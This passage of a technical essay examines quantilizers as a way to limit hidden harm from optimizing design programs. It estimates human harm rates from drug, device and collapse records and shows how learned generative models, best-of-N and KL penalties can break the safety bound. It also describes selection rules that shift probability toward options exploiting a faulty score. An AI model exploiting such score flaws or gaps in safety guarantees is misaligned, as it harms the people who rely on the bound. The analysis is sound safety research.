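where γ(brief) is the share of the record that answers the brief. For "a portable room heater" the formula works well, because many engineers have answered that brief. If nobody has, γ(brief) is zero and the formula is undefined.

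With only a few precedents, the formula's answer is not very useful. Suppose a record holds 12 nursery heaters. Each has a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks the top scorer 83% of the time and the runner-up 17% of the time. This is close to maximizing over the 12 designs. The harm rate is also coarse, because it must be either zero or at least 8.3%.

The engineer could use a broader class of products instead, but it isn't obvious which one. The figures below are invented.

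| Class | Designs | Hazardous | Rate | Bound at q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery heaters | 12 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Portable heaters | 600 | 3 | 0.5% | 5% |
| Household heating | 9,000 | 18 | 0.2% | 2% |
| All appliances | 200,000 | 200 | 0.1% | 1% |

Twelve heaters are too few to establish the 0% rate, and the other rates are for products mostly used outside nurseries. A nursery heater may need a surface that stays cool enough for a toddler to touch, but most portable heaters don't. A quantilizer that sampled from all portable heaters would tend to leave out the cool surface, which adds cost but no heat. The count of three hazardous designs would not include the resulting danger to toddlers.

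A low harm rate across a large record also guarantees little about a small part of it. If the whole record has a harm rate h and a brief covers a share b of it, the harm rate within the brief can be as high as h/b. Portable heaters are 0.3% of the appliances in the table, so the 0.1% rate for all appliances would allow up to a third of the heaters to be hazardous.

The engineer wants the distribution of designs that competent people would produce from this brief. The 12 existing heaters are a small sample from it. The engineer could get a larger sample by giving the brief to 200 engineers and quantilizing the designs they send back. This would make the base well defined even for a brief with no precedents. But those designs would be drafts, with roughly the 4% hazard rate of drafts rather than the 0.2% rate of shipped designs. The briefs for which an automated search would be most useful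 are therefore likely to have the least safe human base.

### Whether a perfect predictor leaves anything to choose from

Commissioning 200 designs is expensive, so an engineer might prefer to have a program predict what people would draw. This raises a puzzle. A sufficiently good predictor, given everything about one engineer and one brief, might be nearly certain which design that engineer will produce. The base would then put almost all of its probability on that design, and a quantilizer would return it at almost any practical value of q. A weaker predictor would leave more spread, but the spread would reflect what the program doesn't know, not designs that the engineer might really have drawn. (A model's errors also affect the bound itself, which is a separate problem.)

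A partial answer is for the program to vary the engineer's circumstances slightly and predict the result each time, since people often pass over an option because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad. For example, the program could change the order of the parts in the catalogue or have the engineer think of a few random words before starting. Together, the predictions would form a base with real spread, however good the predictor is.

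However, some changes of circumstance make the work worse. An engineer who feels slightly colder may draw a heater that is too powerful for the room, and one who has less time may skip a calculation. The changes should affect which ideas come to mind without affecting how carefully the engineer checks them. That seems feasible for many design tasks, but any particular change might also affect the checking.

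The puzzle is less serious for a record of many people's work. Engineers differ in training, employer and taste, so a distribution over all of them has plenty of spread even if each one is perfectly predictable. The program only has to avoid conditioning on the engineer's identity. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of £5 across all engineers, and a tenth of the variance comes from differences between one engineer's attempts at the same brief. If scores are normally distributed, a 0.1-quantilizer over everyone's designs beats the average by £8.77. A 0.1-quantilizer over one engineer's attempts beats that engineer's average by only £2.77, although the harm multiple is 10 in both cases. Restricting the base to one engineer is worthwhile only if that engineer's designs are much safer than other people's.

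An engineer could also create the spread deliberately, by drawing ten different heaters and letting the program pick the best-scoring one, but the later drawings may get less care. If the first has a 0.2% chance of being hazardous and each of the other nine has a 2% chance, the chosen design could be hazardous up to 18% of the time. If all ten were drawn with enough care to keep each one's chance at 0.2%, the limit would be 2%.

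## How often human designs do harm, and how well the rate can be known

The hazard rates for heaters are made up, and an engineer needs a measured h to apply the bound h/q to a real product. Regulators have long records of harm from drugs and medical devices, and structural engineers have compiled collapse rates for buildings and bridges. In all three fields, h depends heavily on what counts as harm.

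### Measured rates in three fields

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications. At least one of these events affected 71 drugs (32.0%), but only three drugs (1.4%) were withdrawn.

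In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) tracked 28,246 devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) process between 2008 and 2017, and 310 that went through premarket approval. Premarket approval is the route for high-risk devices, such as implantable pacemakers, and requires a clinical trial. Follow-up ran to the end of 2019, so it lasted 2 to 12 years. Allowing for the shorter history of newer devices, the researchers estimated the chance of any recall, and of a class I recall, within nine years. Class I is the FDA's most serious category, for devices with a reasonable probability of causing serious injury or death.

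Structural engineers usually report collapses per year. *Development of Safety in Structural Standards* (Proske, 2023) gives median observed rates of 117 collapses a year per million bridges and 3.3 a year per million buildings. The rate for buildings excludes collapses caused by earthquakes and floods. The estimated world stock is 5.25 million bridges and 2 billion buildings. The table shows both rates converted to a whole service life, assuming 100 years for a bridge and 50 for a building.

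| Designs | Harm counted | Period | Rate | Bound at q = 0.1 | Bound at q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New US drugs | Any safety event | 11.7 years (median) | 32.0% | 320% | 3,200% |
| New US drugs | Safety withdrawal | 11.7 years (median) | 1.4% | 14% | 135% |
| 510(k) devices | Any recall | 9 years | 12.6% | 126% | 1,260% |
| 510(k) devices | Class I recall | 9 years | 0.9% | 9% | 90% |
| Premarket-approved devices | Any recall | 9 years | 32.0% | 320% | 3,200% |
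| Premarket-approved devices | Class I recall | 9 years | 5.8% | 58% | 580% |
| Bridges | Collapse | 100 years | 1.2% | 12% | 116% |
| Buildings | Collapse, without earthquakes and floods | 50 years | 0.017% | 0.17% | 1.7% |

The bound exceeds 100% even at q = 0.1 under the broad definitions for drugs and devices, so it places no limit on harm. Under the narrow definitions it is informative at q = 0.1, but at q = 0.01 only the figure for buildings is low enough to be reassuring.

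Later studies of particular groups of drugs found an even wider gap between broad and narrow definitions. Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, examined 52 cancer drugs that reached patients early, on provisional evidence of benefit. By April 2025, 69.2% had some new safety action, usually an added label warning, but only 3.8% had left the market for safety reasons. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* covers US drugs for rare diseases over a median of 6.7 years. Of these, 69.2% also had a safety-related label change, and none were withdrawn for safety reasons. *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 19 of 528 drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009, or 3.6%, later left the market for safety reasons.

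Choosing a narrow definition of harm doesn't make the program safer. The same 0.1-quantilizer over 510(k) devices has no useful limit on recalls in general and a 9% limit on class I recalls. An engineer can also combine the two definitions by weighting each harm by its severity. If a class I recall counts as 1 and any lesser recall as 0.01, then h is 0.9% plus a hundredth of 11.7%, or about 1.02%. At q = 0.1, the expected harm is then at most equivalent to about a 10% chance of a class I recall. The weight of 0.01 is an assumption, but it is easier to defend than the equal weights that a broad count implicitly gives all recalls.

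### Why recorded harm differs from actual harm

Counting withdrawals understates serious harm, because regulators weigh a drug's harms against its benefits. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* gives the example of Iclusig, which left the US market in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots. It returned two months later because its benefits seemed to outweigh its risks for the small group of patients who used it. A count of permanent withdrawals would leave this drug out.

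Recall counts can also overstate how often designs do harm, because many recalls have nothing to do with the design. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2024 recall of 287,892 sutures because a packaging machine had made holes in the wrapping, and a 2025 recall of two lasers whose label lacked a danger symbol. By contrast, a bone putty that could catch fire when a surgeon used an electric cutting tool was dangerous because of its ingredients. An engineer estimating h for designs should read the reasons for each recall before counting it.

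The measured rate also depends on who looks for harm. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compares how four national regulators treated 185 drugs approved for the whole European Union. The French regulator issued safety communications for 28.3% of them and the Spanish regulator for 11.4%. An engineer using the Spanish figure would get a bound two and a half times lower than one using the French figure, although the drugs were nearly the same in both countries. Mooghali and colleagues found safety actions for 12 of the 13 drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. Regulators may have asked for those analyses because they already suspected a problem, but closer study probably also finds more harm.

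Differences between kinds of product can be larger still. In Dubin and colleagues' data, 41 of 1,196 anaesthesia devices cleared through 510(k) had a class I recall, or 3.4%, compared with 6 of 5,375 orthopaedic devices, or 0.11%. The bounds at q = 0.1 are 34% and 1.1%. The 0.8% rate for all 510(k) devices would therefore mislead an engineer in either specialty. But the orthopaedic rate is based on only six recalled devices, and its usual 95% interval runs from about 0.04% to 0.24%.

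Stricter approval doesn't guarantee a lower rate either. Devices with premarket approval needed clinical trials, yet they had 7.3 times the class I recall hazard of 510(k) devices. This is probably because pacemakers are more dangerous than powered wheelchairs, however carefully someone checks them. Engineers need to compare records for the same kind of product, or a strict process for dangerous products will look worse than a lax process for safe ones.

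### How many harmless designs are enough

Suppose an engineer draws n designs from γ independently, examines each one, and finds no harm. The true rate might still be above zero. If a share h of designs is harmful, the chance that all n are harmless is (1 − h)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of h at which this chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact solution, which at this confidence level is

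upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. Any rate above the limit would give a clean sample less than 5% of the time. Drug-safety researchers call this approximation the *rule of three*, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the medical literature first discussed it in 1975. The rule also applies within subgroups, with the subgroup's size in place of n.

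None of the twelve invented nursery heaters is hazardous. Twelve is too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 22.1% on the rate of hazardous designs. At q = 0.1, the bound on the quantilizer's chance of picking a hazardous heater is ten times that, or 221%, so finding no hazards among the twelve is consistent with a quantilizer that always picks a hazardous heater.

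To guarantee expected harm of at most r, the engineer needs h ≤ qr, and so about

n = 3/(qr)

harmless designs. For a limit of 1%, that means 3,000 designs at q = 0.1 and 30,000 at q = 0.01. If one of the designs turns out to be harmful, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the engineer needs about 47,000 designs at q = 0.01, with no more than that one harmful.

The FDA cleared about 2,800 devices a year through the 510(k) process in Dubin and colleagues' study period, so a sample of 30,000 would take more than a decade to accumulate, and many of those devices would be unrelated to the product in question. At 222 new drugs a decade, a sample of 30,000 drugs would take about 1,350 years. A sample of past drugs therefore could never show by itself that a 0.01-quantilizer for drugs is safe at the 1% level.

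The rule also assumes that the designs are independent, and engineering designs often aren't. Dhawan and colleagues cite an analysis of surgical meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Manufacturers had justified each new mesh by its similarity to an earlier one, and 97% of the new meshes traced back to six devices from before 1976. If one of those six had a flaw that every descendant inherited, examining hundreds of meshes would reveal little more about that flaw than examining the six. Suppose 30,000 designs fall into 300 equally large families, and each hazard affects every design in a family or none. The effective sample size is then 300, the upper limit on h is 1%, and the bound at q = 0.01 rises from 1% to 100%.

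Finding no harm in a sample is also weak evidence of safety unless the search could have detected it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the search for harm was, how many patients it covered and for how long.

### Rare harms with very high costs

Expected harm depends on cost as well as frequency. Suppose one design in 100,000 causes a disaster that costs a million units. It adds 1,000,000/100,000 = 10 units to the average harm per design. A random sample of 10,000 designs misses it with probability

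(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%.

If all the other designs together contribute an average of 1 unit, the engineer will usually estimate h at about 1, when it is actually 11. At q = 0.1, the engineer would calculate a bound of 10 units instead of 110. If the disastrous design also scores well, the 0.1-quantilizer picks it once in 10,000 draws, which alone adds an average of 100 units of harm per draw.

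In the other 10% of samples, the estimate is far too high, because a single disaster among 10,000 designs adds 100 units to the sample average, ten times what disasters contribute to the true average. The estimates average out to the correct value over many samples, but almost no individual sample gives a value near 11.

A larger sample helps only if the engineer knows the most harm a design can do. If no design can do more than C units of harm and all n sampled designs are harmless, the rule of three gives h ≤ 3C/n with 95% confidence. If C is a million units, showing that h is at most 1 unit takes three million harmless designs. Without a limit on harm, even a huge sample of harmless designs gives no upper limit on h, because the sample could have missed a rarer and greater harm. The harm multiple of 1/q still holds, but the engineer can't convert it into an amount of harm.

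Building collapses have this kind of tail. In *Comparison of the Collapse Frequency and Failure Probability of Buildings*, Proske and Schmid (2022) estimate that including earthquakes and floods would raise the ordinary collapse rate by a factor of 3 to 20. A factor of 20 would raise the bound for a 50-year life at q = 0.1 from 0.17% to 3.3%. By their figures, earthquakes destroyed an average of about 84,000 houses a year worldwide from 2015 to 2020. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti alone destroyed 250,000 buildings, about three times that yearly average, and an engineer who looked only at 2015 to 2020 would miss it.

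Where the record is too short, an engineer can calculate failure probabilities from a physical model instead. Proske compares the medians of such calculations with observed collapse rates for eight types of structure. The calculated median is between 1.15 and 3.2 times the observed one for seven types, and slightly below it for nuclear power plants. This agreement between medians is encouraging, but Proske and Schmid found that individual calculations for buildings ranged from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻¹ a year. They also note that building standards generally leave human error out of the calculation. More importantly for quantilization, a model leaves out any failure that nobody thought to include, and hidden harm consists largely of such failures.

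### Harms that appear late or with wide use

Even a thorough record takes time to accumulate. In Downing and colleagues' study, the median time from a drug's approval to its first safety event was 4.2 years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study of drug labels in which half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction, and the chance of a new boxed warning or a withdrawal reached 20% over 25 years. If other designs followed the same pattern, a seven-year count would catch about half of the eventual harm, and the engineer would have to double the measured h.

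The recalls that Dhawan and colleagues list include one for a tissue expander, a temporary implant that stretches the skin before breast reconstruction. Allergan made the device with a textured surface, and its 510(k) number dates the application to 2010. It was put under a class I recall in 2019 because breast implants with this kind of surface had a higher incidence of a rare cancer of the immune system. The recall entry lists 4,026,287 units. A rare cancer that takes years to develop is nearly impossible to find in a trial of a few hundred patients, and a designer in 2010 who sampled textured devices already in use would probably have counted them as harmless.

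As a precaution, an engineer could restrict the base distribution to designs with, say, 20 years of use. Their harm rate is better known, but it may also be higher. Proske estimates that the collapse rate of bridges has been falling by a factor of about 4.7 per century, partly because standards and maintenance have improved. An engineer who uses only old designs gives up some of that progress in return for a more reliable estimate of h.

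New types of design often spread before anyone can know their long-term record. Proske describes a boom in cable bridges in France that began in 1830 and produced more than 200 within a few years. The boom ended when the Basse-Chaîne bridge collapsed in 1850 and killed more than 200 people. An engineer in the 1830s had plenty of cable bridges to copy, but every one from the boom was less than ten years old.

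In other cases the harm itself depends on how many people use the design. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) replaced toxic and flammable gases in household refrigerators from the 1930s and made the refrigerators safer for their owners. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, and governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Inspecting individual refrigerators would never have revealed the problem, because the damage came from the total amount of gas that people released.

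If every kilogram of gas does the same damage, total harm is the sum over all refrigerators, and the bound still applies. But damage may grow faster than use. Suppose the harm from each refrigerator is proportional to the number that use the same gas, and 1% of designs use it. If every manufacturer adopts a 0.1-quantilizer and the share rises to 10%, there are ten times as many of these refrigerators and each does ten times the harm, so total harm rises a hundredfold, although the harm multiple is 10. The theorem applies only if a design's harm c(x) is the same whether the design comes from γ or from the quantilizer, and here widespread use of quantilizers changes that harm. To restore the bound, the engineer would need to know each design's harm at the new level of use, which nobody has observed.

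### The bound as a comparison with human practice

A defender of quantilization can reply that the bound is comparative. Nobody knows the exact harm rate of human designs, but people build them anyway. For any harm that meets the theorem's assumptions, a q-quantilizer's rate is at most 1/q times the human rate, whether or not anyone has measured it. An engineer could have given that guarantee for textured implants in 2010 without knowing about the cancer linked to them.

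The reply is strongest for common hazards. A probability can't exceed 100%, so for a harm that is either present or absent, the quantilizer can be at most 1/h times as bad as human practice, where h is the human rate of harm, even when 1/q is larger. With 32% of new drugs affected by a safety event, that limit is about 3.1 for every q. If 95% of refrigerators in some year contained CFCs, a quantilizer could have raised the share by at most 5 percentage points. The bounds of several hundred per cent in the table don't limit the absolute probability of harm, but those are also the cases where the quantilizer has the least room to do worse than people do.

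The comparative reading also lets an engineer set q without estimating h. A manufacturer that would accept up to twice its present rate of hidden harm, whatever that rate is, can choose q = 0.5. For products with a long and tolerable safety record, this seems more honest than dividing a poorly measured h by a target.

This argument is less convincing for rare, severe harms, because their rate could rise by the full factor of 1/q, and a large increase may be intolerable. About 0.9% of 510(k) devices have a class I recall within nine years, or roughly 25 of the 2,800 that the FDA clears in a year. If a 0.1-quantilizer over such devices designed all of them, the bound would allow up to about 250. People who accept the present number haven't necessarily agreed to ten times as many.

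People also change their designs when they discover a hazard, but a stored base distribution stays the same until somebody edits it. A program whose record ended in 2018 could go on proposing the textured tissue expander after the 2019 recall. It might do no more than ten times the harm of 2018 designs, but far more than ten times the harm of the designs people used after the recall. For the tenfold limit to hold relative to current practice, the engineer has to remove designs from the base as soon as they are recalled.

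## The bound when the base distribution is learned

An engineer who trains a generative model on human designs gets an approximation γ̂ of the base distribution γ, and the quantilizer then draws from γ̂. Taylor's theorem still applies, with γ̂ in place of γ, so the expected hidden harm is at most ĥ/q, where

ĥ = Σ γ̂(x) c(x)

is the harm rate of the model's own designs. But records of fires, recalls and collapses measure h, the rate for human designs. Nobody has built most of the designs that a model proposes, so there is no accident record from which to estimate ĥ. The engineer has to work out how far ĥ can exceed h, which depends on how γ̂ differs from γ.

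### Three conditions on the model

The best case is a model that never gives any design more than M times its probability under γ:

γ̂(x) ≤ Mγ(x) for every x.

As in the proof of Taylor's theorem, it follows that ĥ ≤ Mh, so

expected hidden harm ≤ Mh/q.

With M = 2 and q = 0.1, the harm multiple is 20. The condition limits only how much the model can overestimate a design's probability. If the model gives zero probability to designs that make up 1% of γ and rescales the rest, M is 1/0.99, which raises the bound by only about 1%.

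Suppose instead that the engineer knows only the total variation distance ε between γ̂ and γ. This equals the total probability that the model places on designs in excess of what γ gives them:

ε = Σ max(γ̂(x) − γ(x), 0).

If no design can do more than C units of harm, this excess adds at most εC to the harm rate. Therefore ĥ ≤ h + εC, and

expected hidden harm ≤ (h + εC)/q.

For a hazard that is either present or absent, C is 1. The total variation bound must cover the case where all the misplaced probability is on hazardous designs, so it is often pessimistic. For example, the model that misses 1% of γ has ε = 1%. For the invented heaters at q = 0.1, this gives a total variation bound of 12%, while the bound from M is 2.02%.

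A combined bound is useful for a model that is roughly right about most designs and badly wrong about a few. Let e be the total probability that the model places above the cap Mγ(x), which is the measure of excess that Sriraman and Block use for selection rules. The same argument gives

expected hidden harm ≤ (Mh + eC)/q.

Suppose a heater model misplaces 30% of its probability, but only 0.01% of its total probability is in excess of twice what γ assigns. At q = 0.1, the total variation bound is then 302%, which is useless because it exceeds 100%, while the combined bound is 4.1%.

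If harm has no upper limit, a small ε does not limit expected harm. Suppose the model gives a probability of one in a million to a top-scoring design that γ never produces. A 0.1-quantilizer picks that design once in 100,000 draws on average. If the design causes a £1 billion disaster, it adds £10,000 to the expected harm of each draw, and a larger disaster would add more. None of this affects h. The result follows from a theorem that Carey proves for any strategy that can pick an option outside the base distribution.

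The bound can also fail badly when γ includes the design. If γ gives the disastrous design a probability of one in a billion and the model gives it one in a million, ε can be as low as about one in a million. But the density ratio is still 1,000, so the harm multiple at q = 0.1 can reach 10,000.

### A model that invents one heater in a hundred

Suppose a model samples from the heater distribution γ 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time it proposes a heater that no engineer would draw, perhaps one with the heating wire touching a thin casing. These invented heaters are all hazardous, and each scores £50, more than any heater in γ. The total variation distance between the model's distribution and γ is exactly 1%.

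At q = 0.1, the quantilizer takes the top tenth of γ̂. This consists of the invented heaters (1% of γ̂), the extreme heaters (0.099%) and enough good heaters to make up the rest (8.901%). One good heater in 1,000 is hazardous, so the expected harm is

(1% + 0.099% + 0.0089%) / 0.1 ≈ 11.1%.

| q | Harm with γ | Harm with γ̂ | Bound (h + ε)/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% | 1.20% | 1.20% |
| 0.5 | 0.30% | 2.30% | 2.40% |
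| 0.1 | 1.10% | 11.1% | 12.0% |
| 0.02 | 5.10% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 0.01 | 10.1% | 100% | 120% |

At q = 0.01, the quantilizer selects only invented heaters, all of which are hazardous. It discards the 99% of designs that the model gets right.

At q = 0.1, the average score rises from £30.10 to £32.10, so the model's error looks like a small improvement when judged by the score alone. But if each hazard costs £100, the average true value falls from £29.00 to £21.02, barely above the £20.81 from copying existing heaters.

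This example assumes the worst about where the error falls. The model's 1% error might instead fall on nonsense, such as heaters with no heating wire. A 0.1-quantilizer would never pick those, because they would score close to zero. The dangerous errors are designs that score well but fail in some way the score doesn't measure. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* raises the same worry about language models, where harder selection makes the output more likely to come from something other than the human behaviour the model was meant to imitate.

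### How small the error has to be

In the worst case, the model's errors make up a share ε/q of the selected designs. An ε of 1% is therefore tolerable at q = 0.5, where that share is 2%, but disastrous at q = 0.01, where it is 100%. To keep errors from adding more than one percentage point to the risk, the engineer needs ε ≤ 0.01q, which is 0.1% at q = 0.1 and 0.01% at q = 0.01.

Best-of-N has the same problem, with N in place of 1/q. If the model invents one heater in a hundred and the invented ones always score highest, best-of-N picks an invented heater whenever at least one of its N draws is invented. This happens 9.6% of the time for N = 10 and 63% of the time for N = 100. Using more compute to draw more samples makes the result worse unless the model improves at the same rate.

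To preserve most of the benefit of a safe base, ε also has to be small compared with h, so safer human designs require a more accurate model. For a hazard that is either present or absent, the model's errors at most double the bound if ε ≤ h. This limits ε to 0.2% for the invented heaters and to 0.017% for buildings, based on their measured collapse rate over 50 years. With ε = 1% and q = 0.1, the bound for heaters rises from 2% to 12%, a factor of six, while the bound for buildings rises from 0.17% to 10.2%, a factor of 60.

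An engineer can avoid dividing the error by q by selecting first and learning afterwards, as Carey did in the game experiments. If the trained model's total variation distance from the exact quantilizer is ε′, the expected harm is at most

h/q + ε′C.

For the heaters at q = 0.1, an ε′ of 1% gives a bound of 3% instead of 12%. But the model learns from only a tenth of the examples, so ε′ is likely to be larger than ε. The two effects cancel if error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, but selecting first is still better if error is inversely proportional to the square root of that number. Carey points out another gap in the guarantee: even the full record is only a sample from the base distribution.

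### Why training does not reveal the error

Developers usually train a generative model by minimizing its *log-loss*, the average of −log γ̂(x) over the designs in the record. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to something people actually made. As *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains, this amounts to minimizing a KL divergence,

KL(γ‖γ̂) = Σ γ(x) log(γ(x)/γ̂(x)),

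because the expected log-loss is this divergence plus the entropy of γ, which is the same for every model.

The average here is over human designs, so a design that γ never produces contributes nothing to the sum, however much probability the model gives it. Such designs affect the loss only indirectly, by taking probability away from human designs. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) likewise notes that this objective has no explicit mechanism for suppressing probability where the true density is small.

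In the heater example, the model gives every real heater 99% of its correct probability. The ratio γ/γ̂ is therefore 1/0.99 for every real heater, and

KL(γ‖γ̂) = log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats.

The loss is the same whether the other 1% consists of harmless oddities or heaters that catch fire. Baumann, Hein and colleagues (2026) derive the general form of this term in *Parity Supervision as a Driver of Generalization in Quantum Generative Modeling*. If S is the set of valid outputs, probability outside S adds log(1/γ̂(S)) to the divergence. They chose this direction of KL because they wanted to measure whether a model neglects outputs that matter. A quantilizer's safety depends on avoiding the opposite failure, in which the model gives too much probability to outputs it should rarely or never produce.

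The reverse divergence, KL(γ̂‖γ), averages over the model's designs. It is infinite for the heater model because the model produces heaters that have zero probability under γ. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that this can happen even when a model gets the frequency of each part exactly right. Suppose half of all heaters have a hot element in a metal casing, and the other half have a cool element in a plastic casing. A model that fills in the element and casing at the same time, independently, puts a hot element in a plastic casing a quarter of the time. KL(γ‖γ̂) is then only log 2, or 0.69 nats, but KL(γ̂‖γ) is infinite.

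Developers can't train directly on the reverse divergence, because calculating it requires γ(x) for each design the model proposes, and the record contains samples from γ but not these probabilities. They also can't treat every design missing from the record as an error, because a useful model has to propose new designs. The record alone can't show whether engineers would occasionally draw a given new design or never draw it.

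The total loss can hide much larger errors. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) describes a model that produces noise 99% of the time and draws from a good model the other 1%. Its log-loss is at most log 100, or 4.61 nats, higher than the good model's. For images of only 32 by 32 pixels, different models' log-losses can differ by thousands of nats, so the noise makes little difference to the comparison. A model of detailed engineering designs, which can also contain thousands of numbers, could have the same problem.

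Even a perfectly accurate measurement of the loss would not show how close the model is to γ. If a heater model has a log-loss of 50 nats, γ might have an entropy of 50 nats and the model might be perfect. Or γ might have an entropy of 49.99 nats, and one in a hundred of the model's heaters might be designs that γ would never produce. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *The Coverage Principle* that the KL divergence from the data distribution can't in general be estimated, because it depends on the unknown probabilities of the data.

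They propose a different measure, *coverage*, to predict how well best-of-N will work. Coverage is based on how often a draw from the true distribution is at least N times rarer under the model than under the true distribution. They prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed at a task, and find that it can predict success better than KL does. But the contaminated heater model has essentially perfect coverage, because it makes no real heater more than about 1% too rare. Coverage measures whether a model can find good designs, and such a model can also produce dangerous ones.

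### What a low log-loss guarantees

Suppose somebody could certify that the model's log-loss is within a given amount of the best possible, so that KL(γ‖γ̂) has a known limit. *Pinsker's inequality* converts this into a limit on total variation distance. With KL in nats, as *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives it,

ε ≤ √(KL/2).

An excess loss of 0.02 nats therefore allows ε to be as large as 0.1. At q = 0.1, the bound for the heaters is then (0.002 + 0.1)/0.1, or 102%, which guarantees nothing. The bound is this weak because ε scales with the square root of the excess loss, so reducing ε by a factor of 10 requires an excess loss 100 times smaller. Reducing ε to 0.002, the heaters' base harm rate, requires an excess loss of at most 0.000008 nats.

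Pinsker's inequality is too pessimistic about rare hazards, however. An ε of 0.1 at a cost of 0.02 nats is possible only for events that are fairly common under γ, such as one whose probability rises from 45% to 55%. For a hazard with base rate h, the exact constraint is

h log(h/ĥ) + (1 − h) log((1 − h)/(1 − ĥ)) ≤ KL(γ‖γ̂).

This has no simple solution for ĥ, but *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that it can be solved numerically and that the result is much tighter than Pinsker's inequality when the probabilities are small. With h = 0.2% and an excess loss of 0.02 nats, ĥ is at most 2.7%, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks a hazardous heater at most 27% of the time. This limit is far above the 2% for an exact base. To keep the bound below 4%, the excess loss has to be at most 0.0006 nats.

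Such small losses are hard to achieve for a whole design. Chen and colleagues prove that some data distributions are hard to learn accurately, even in a simple family of sequence models with one parameter. When a program learns such a distribution from n sequences of length H, the KL divergence for a whole sequence is at least H/(4n) with probability at least a quarter. If each design takes 8,000 symbols to describe and the record holds 100,000 designs, this bound is 0.02 nats. Few kinds of product have nearly that many recorded designs.

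*Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) gives a more encouraging result for the error in the heater example. It studies a program that chooses among a finite set of candidate models, one of which is exactly right. Keeping the total variation distance below ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². But when the true distribution never produces an invalid output, keeping the chosen model's share of invalid outputs below ε takes a number proportional only to 1/ε. For a limit of 0.1%, this reduces the number from a million to a thousand, before multiplying by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

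A small loss on each example adds up over the record. Each human heater is 1/0.99 times as likely under γ as under the contaminated model, so after 1,000 heaters the whole record is about 23,000 times as likely under γ. A program with γ among its candidates would almost certainly rank γ above the contaminated model.

In practice, γ may not be among the program's candidate distributions. Suppose engineers choose gaps between the wire and the casing spread evenly from 4 mm to 8 mm, but the model can only represent the gap with a normal distribution. The best fit has a mean of 6 mm and a standard deviation of 1.15 mm, so it puts about 4.2% of gaps below 4 mm. More data will not change this. If scores differ only because smaller gaps are cheaper, about 42% of a 0.1-quantilizer's heaters will have a smaller gap than any engineer would choose.

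A large neural network can represent far more shapes than a normal curve can, but the number of candidates is enormous. One million parameters at 16 bits each allow 2^16,000,000 networks, a number whose natural logarithm is about 11 million. For a limit of 0.1% on invalid outputs, Rittler and Chaudhuri's result would require around 11 billion designs, up to a constant factor. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than such counts suggest, so this figure is a poor guide to how they will perform, but it does mean that the theorem can't be used to certify them for engineering.

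Rittler and Chaudhuri also show how keeping the log-loss finite can make a model less safe. The loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to any design that people make, so they mix the trained model with a small share of the uniform distribution over all possible outputs. They keep that share small enough to meet the chosen limit on invalid outputs, but it gives some probability to designs that no human would make. If any of those designs could do unlimited harm, there would be no bound on harm.

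### Closeness to the model and closeness to people

The same difficulty affects programs that use a KL penalty in place of a quantilizer. KL divergence doesn't obey the *triangle inequality*, by which the ordinary distance between two points is never more than the distance by way of a third. So even if the selection rule stays close to the model, and the model is close to human practice, the rule may not be close to human practice.

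*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) gives a short counterexample. In a heater version of it, human engineers always fit an earth wire, the model leaves it out 0.5% of the time, and the selection rule just copies the model.

- KL(rule‖model) is zero, because the two are identical.
- KL(human‖model) is log(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats.
- KL(rule‖human) is infinite, because the rule sometimes does what the humans never do.

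The same construction works for any positive limit on the first two divergences, however small. Cohen and colleagues point out that training a model to imitate people can typically be expected to make only KL(human‖model) small. Penalizing KL(rule‖model) therefore does not ensure that KL(rule‖human), the divergence that matters for safety, is small.

Limits on density ratios multiply. If the selection rule makes no design more than 1/q times as likely as the model does, and the model makes none more than M times as likely as γ does, then the rule makes none more than M/q times as likely as γ does. Limits on total variation distance add, by the triangle inequality, but they are a poor constraint on a selection rule. Cohen and colleagues prove that a program that maximizes its objective under such a limit raises the probability only of actions it rates as optimal. Even with a perfect model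 of human behaviour, it would shift as much probability as the limit allows to the options most likely to exploit a faulty score.

### Errors in the score and errors in the base

The bound h/q holds for any score, but it may not hold if the learned model of the base distribution is wrong. This is because h measures harm under the true base distribution γ, while the quantilizer samples from the model.

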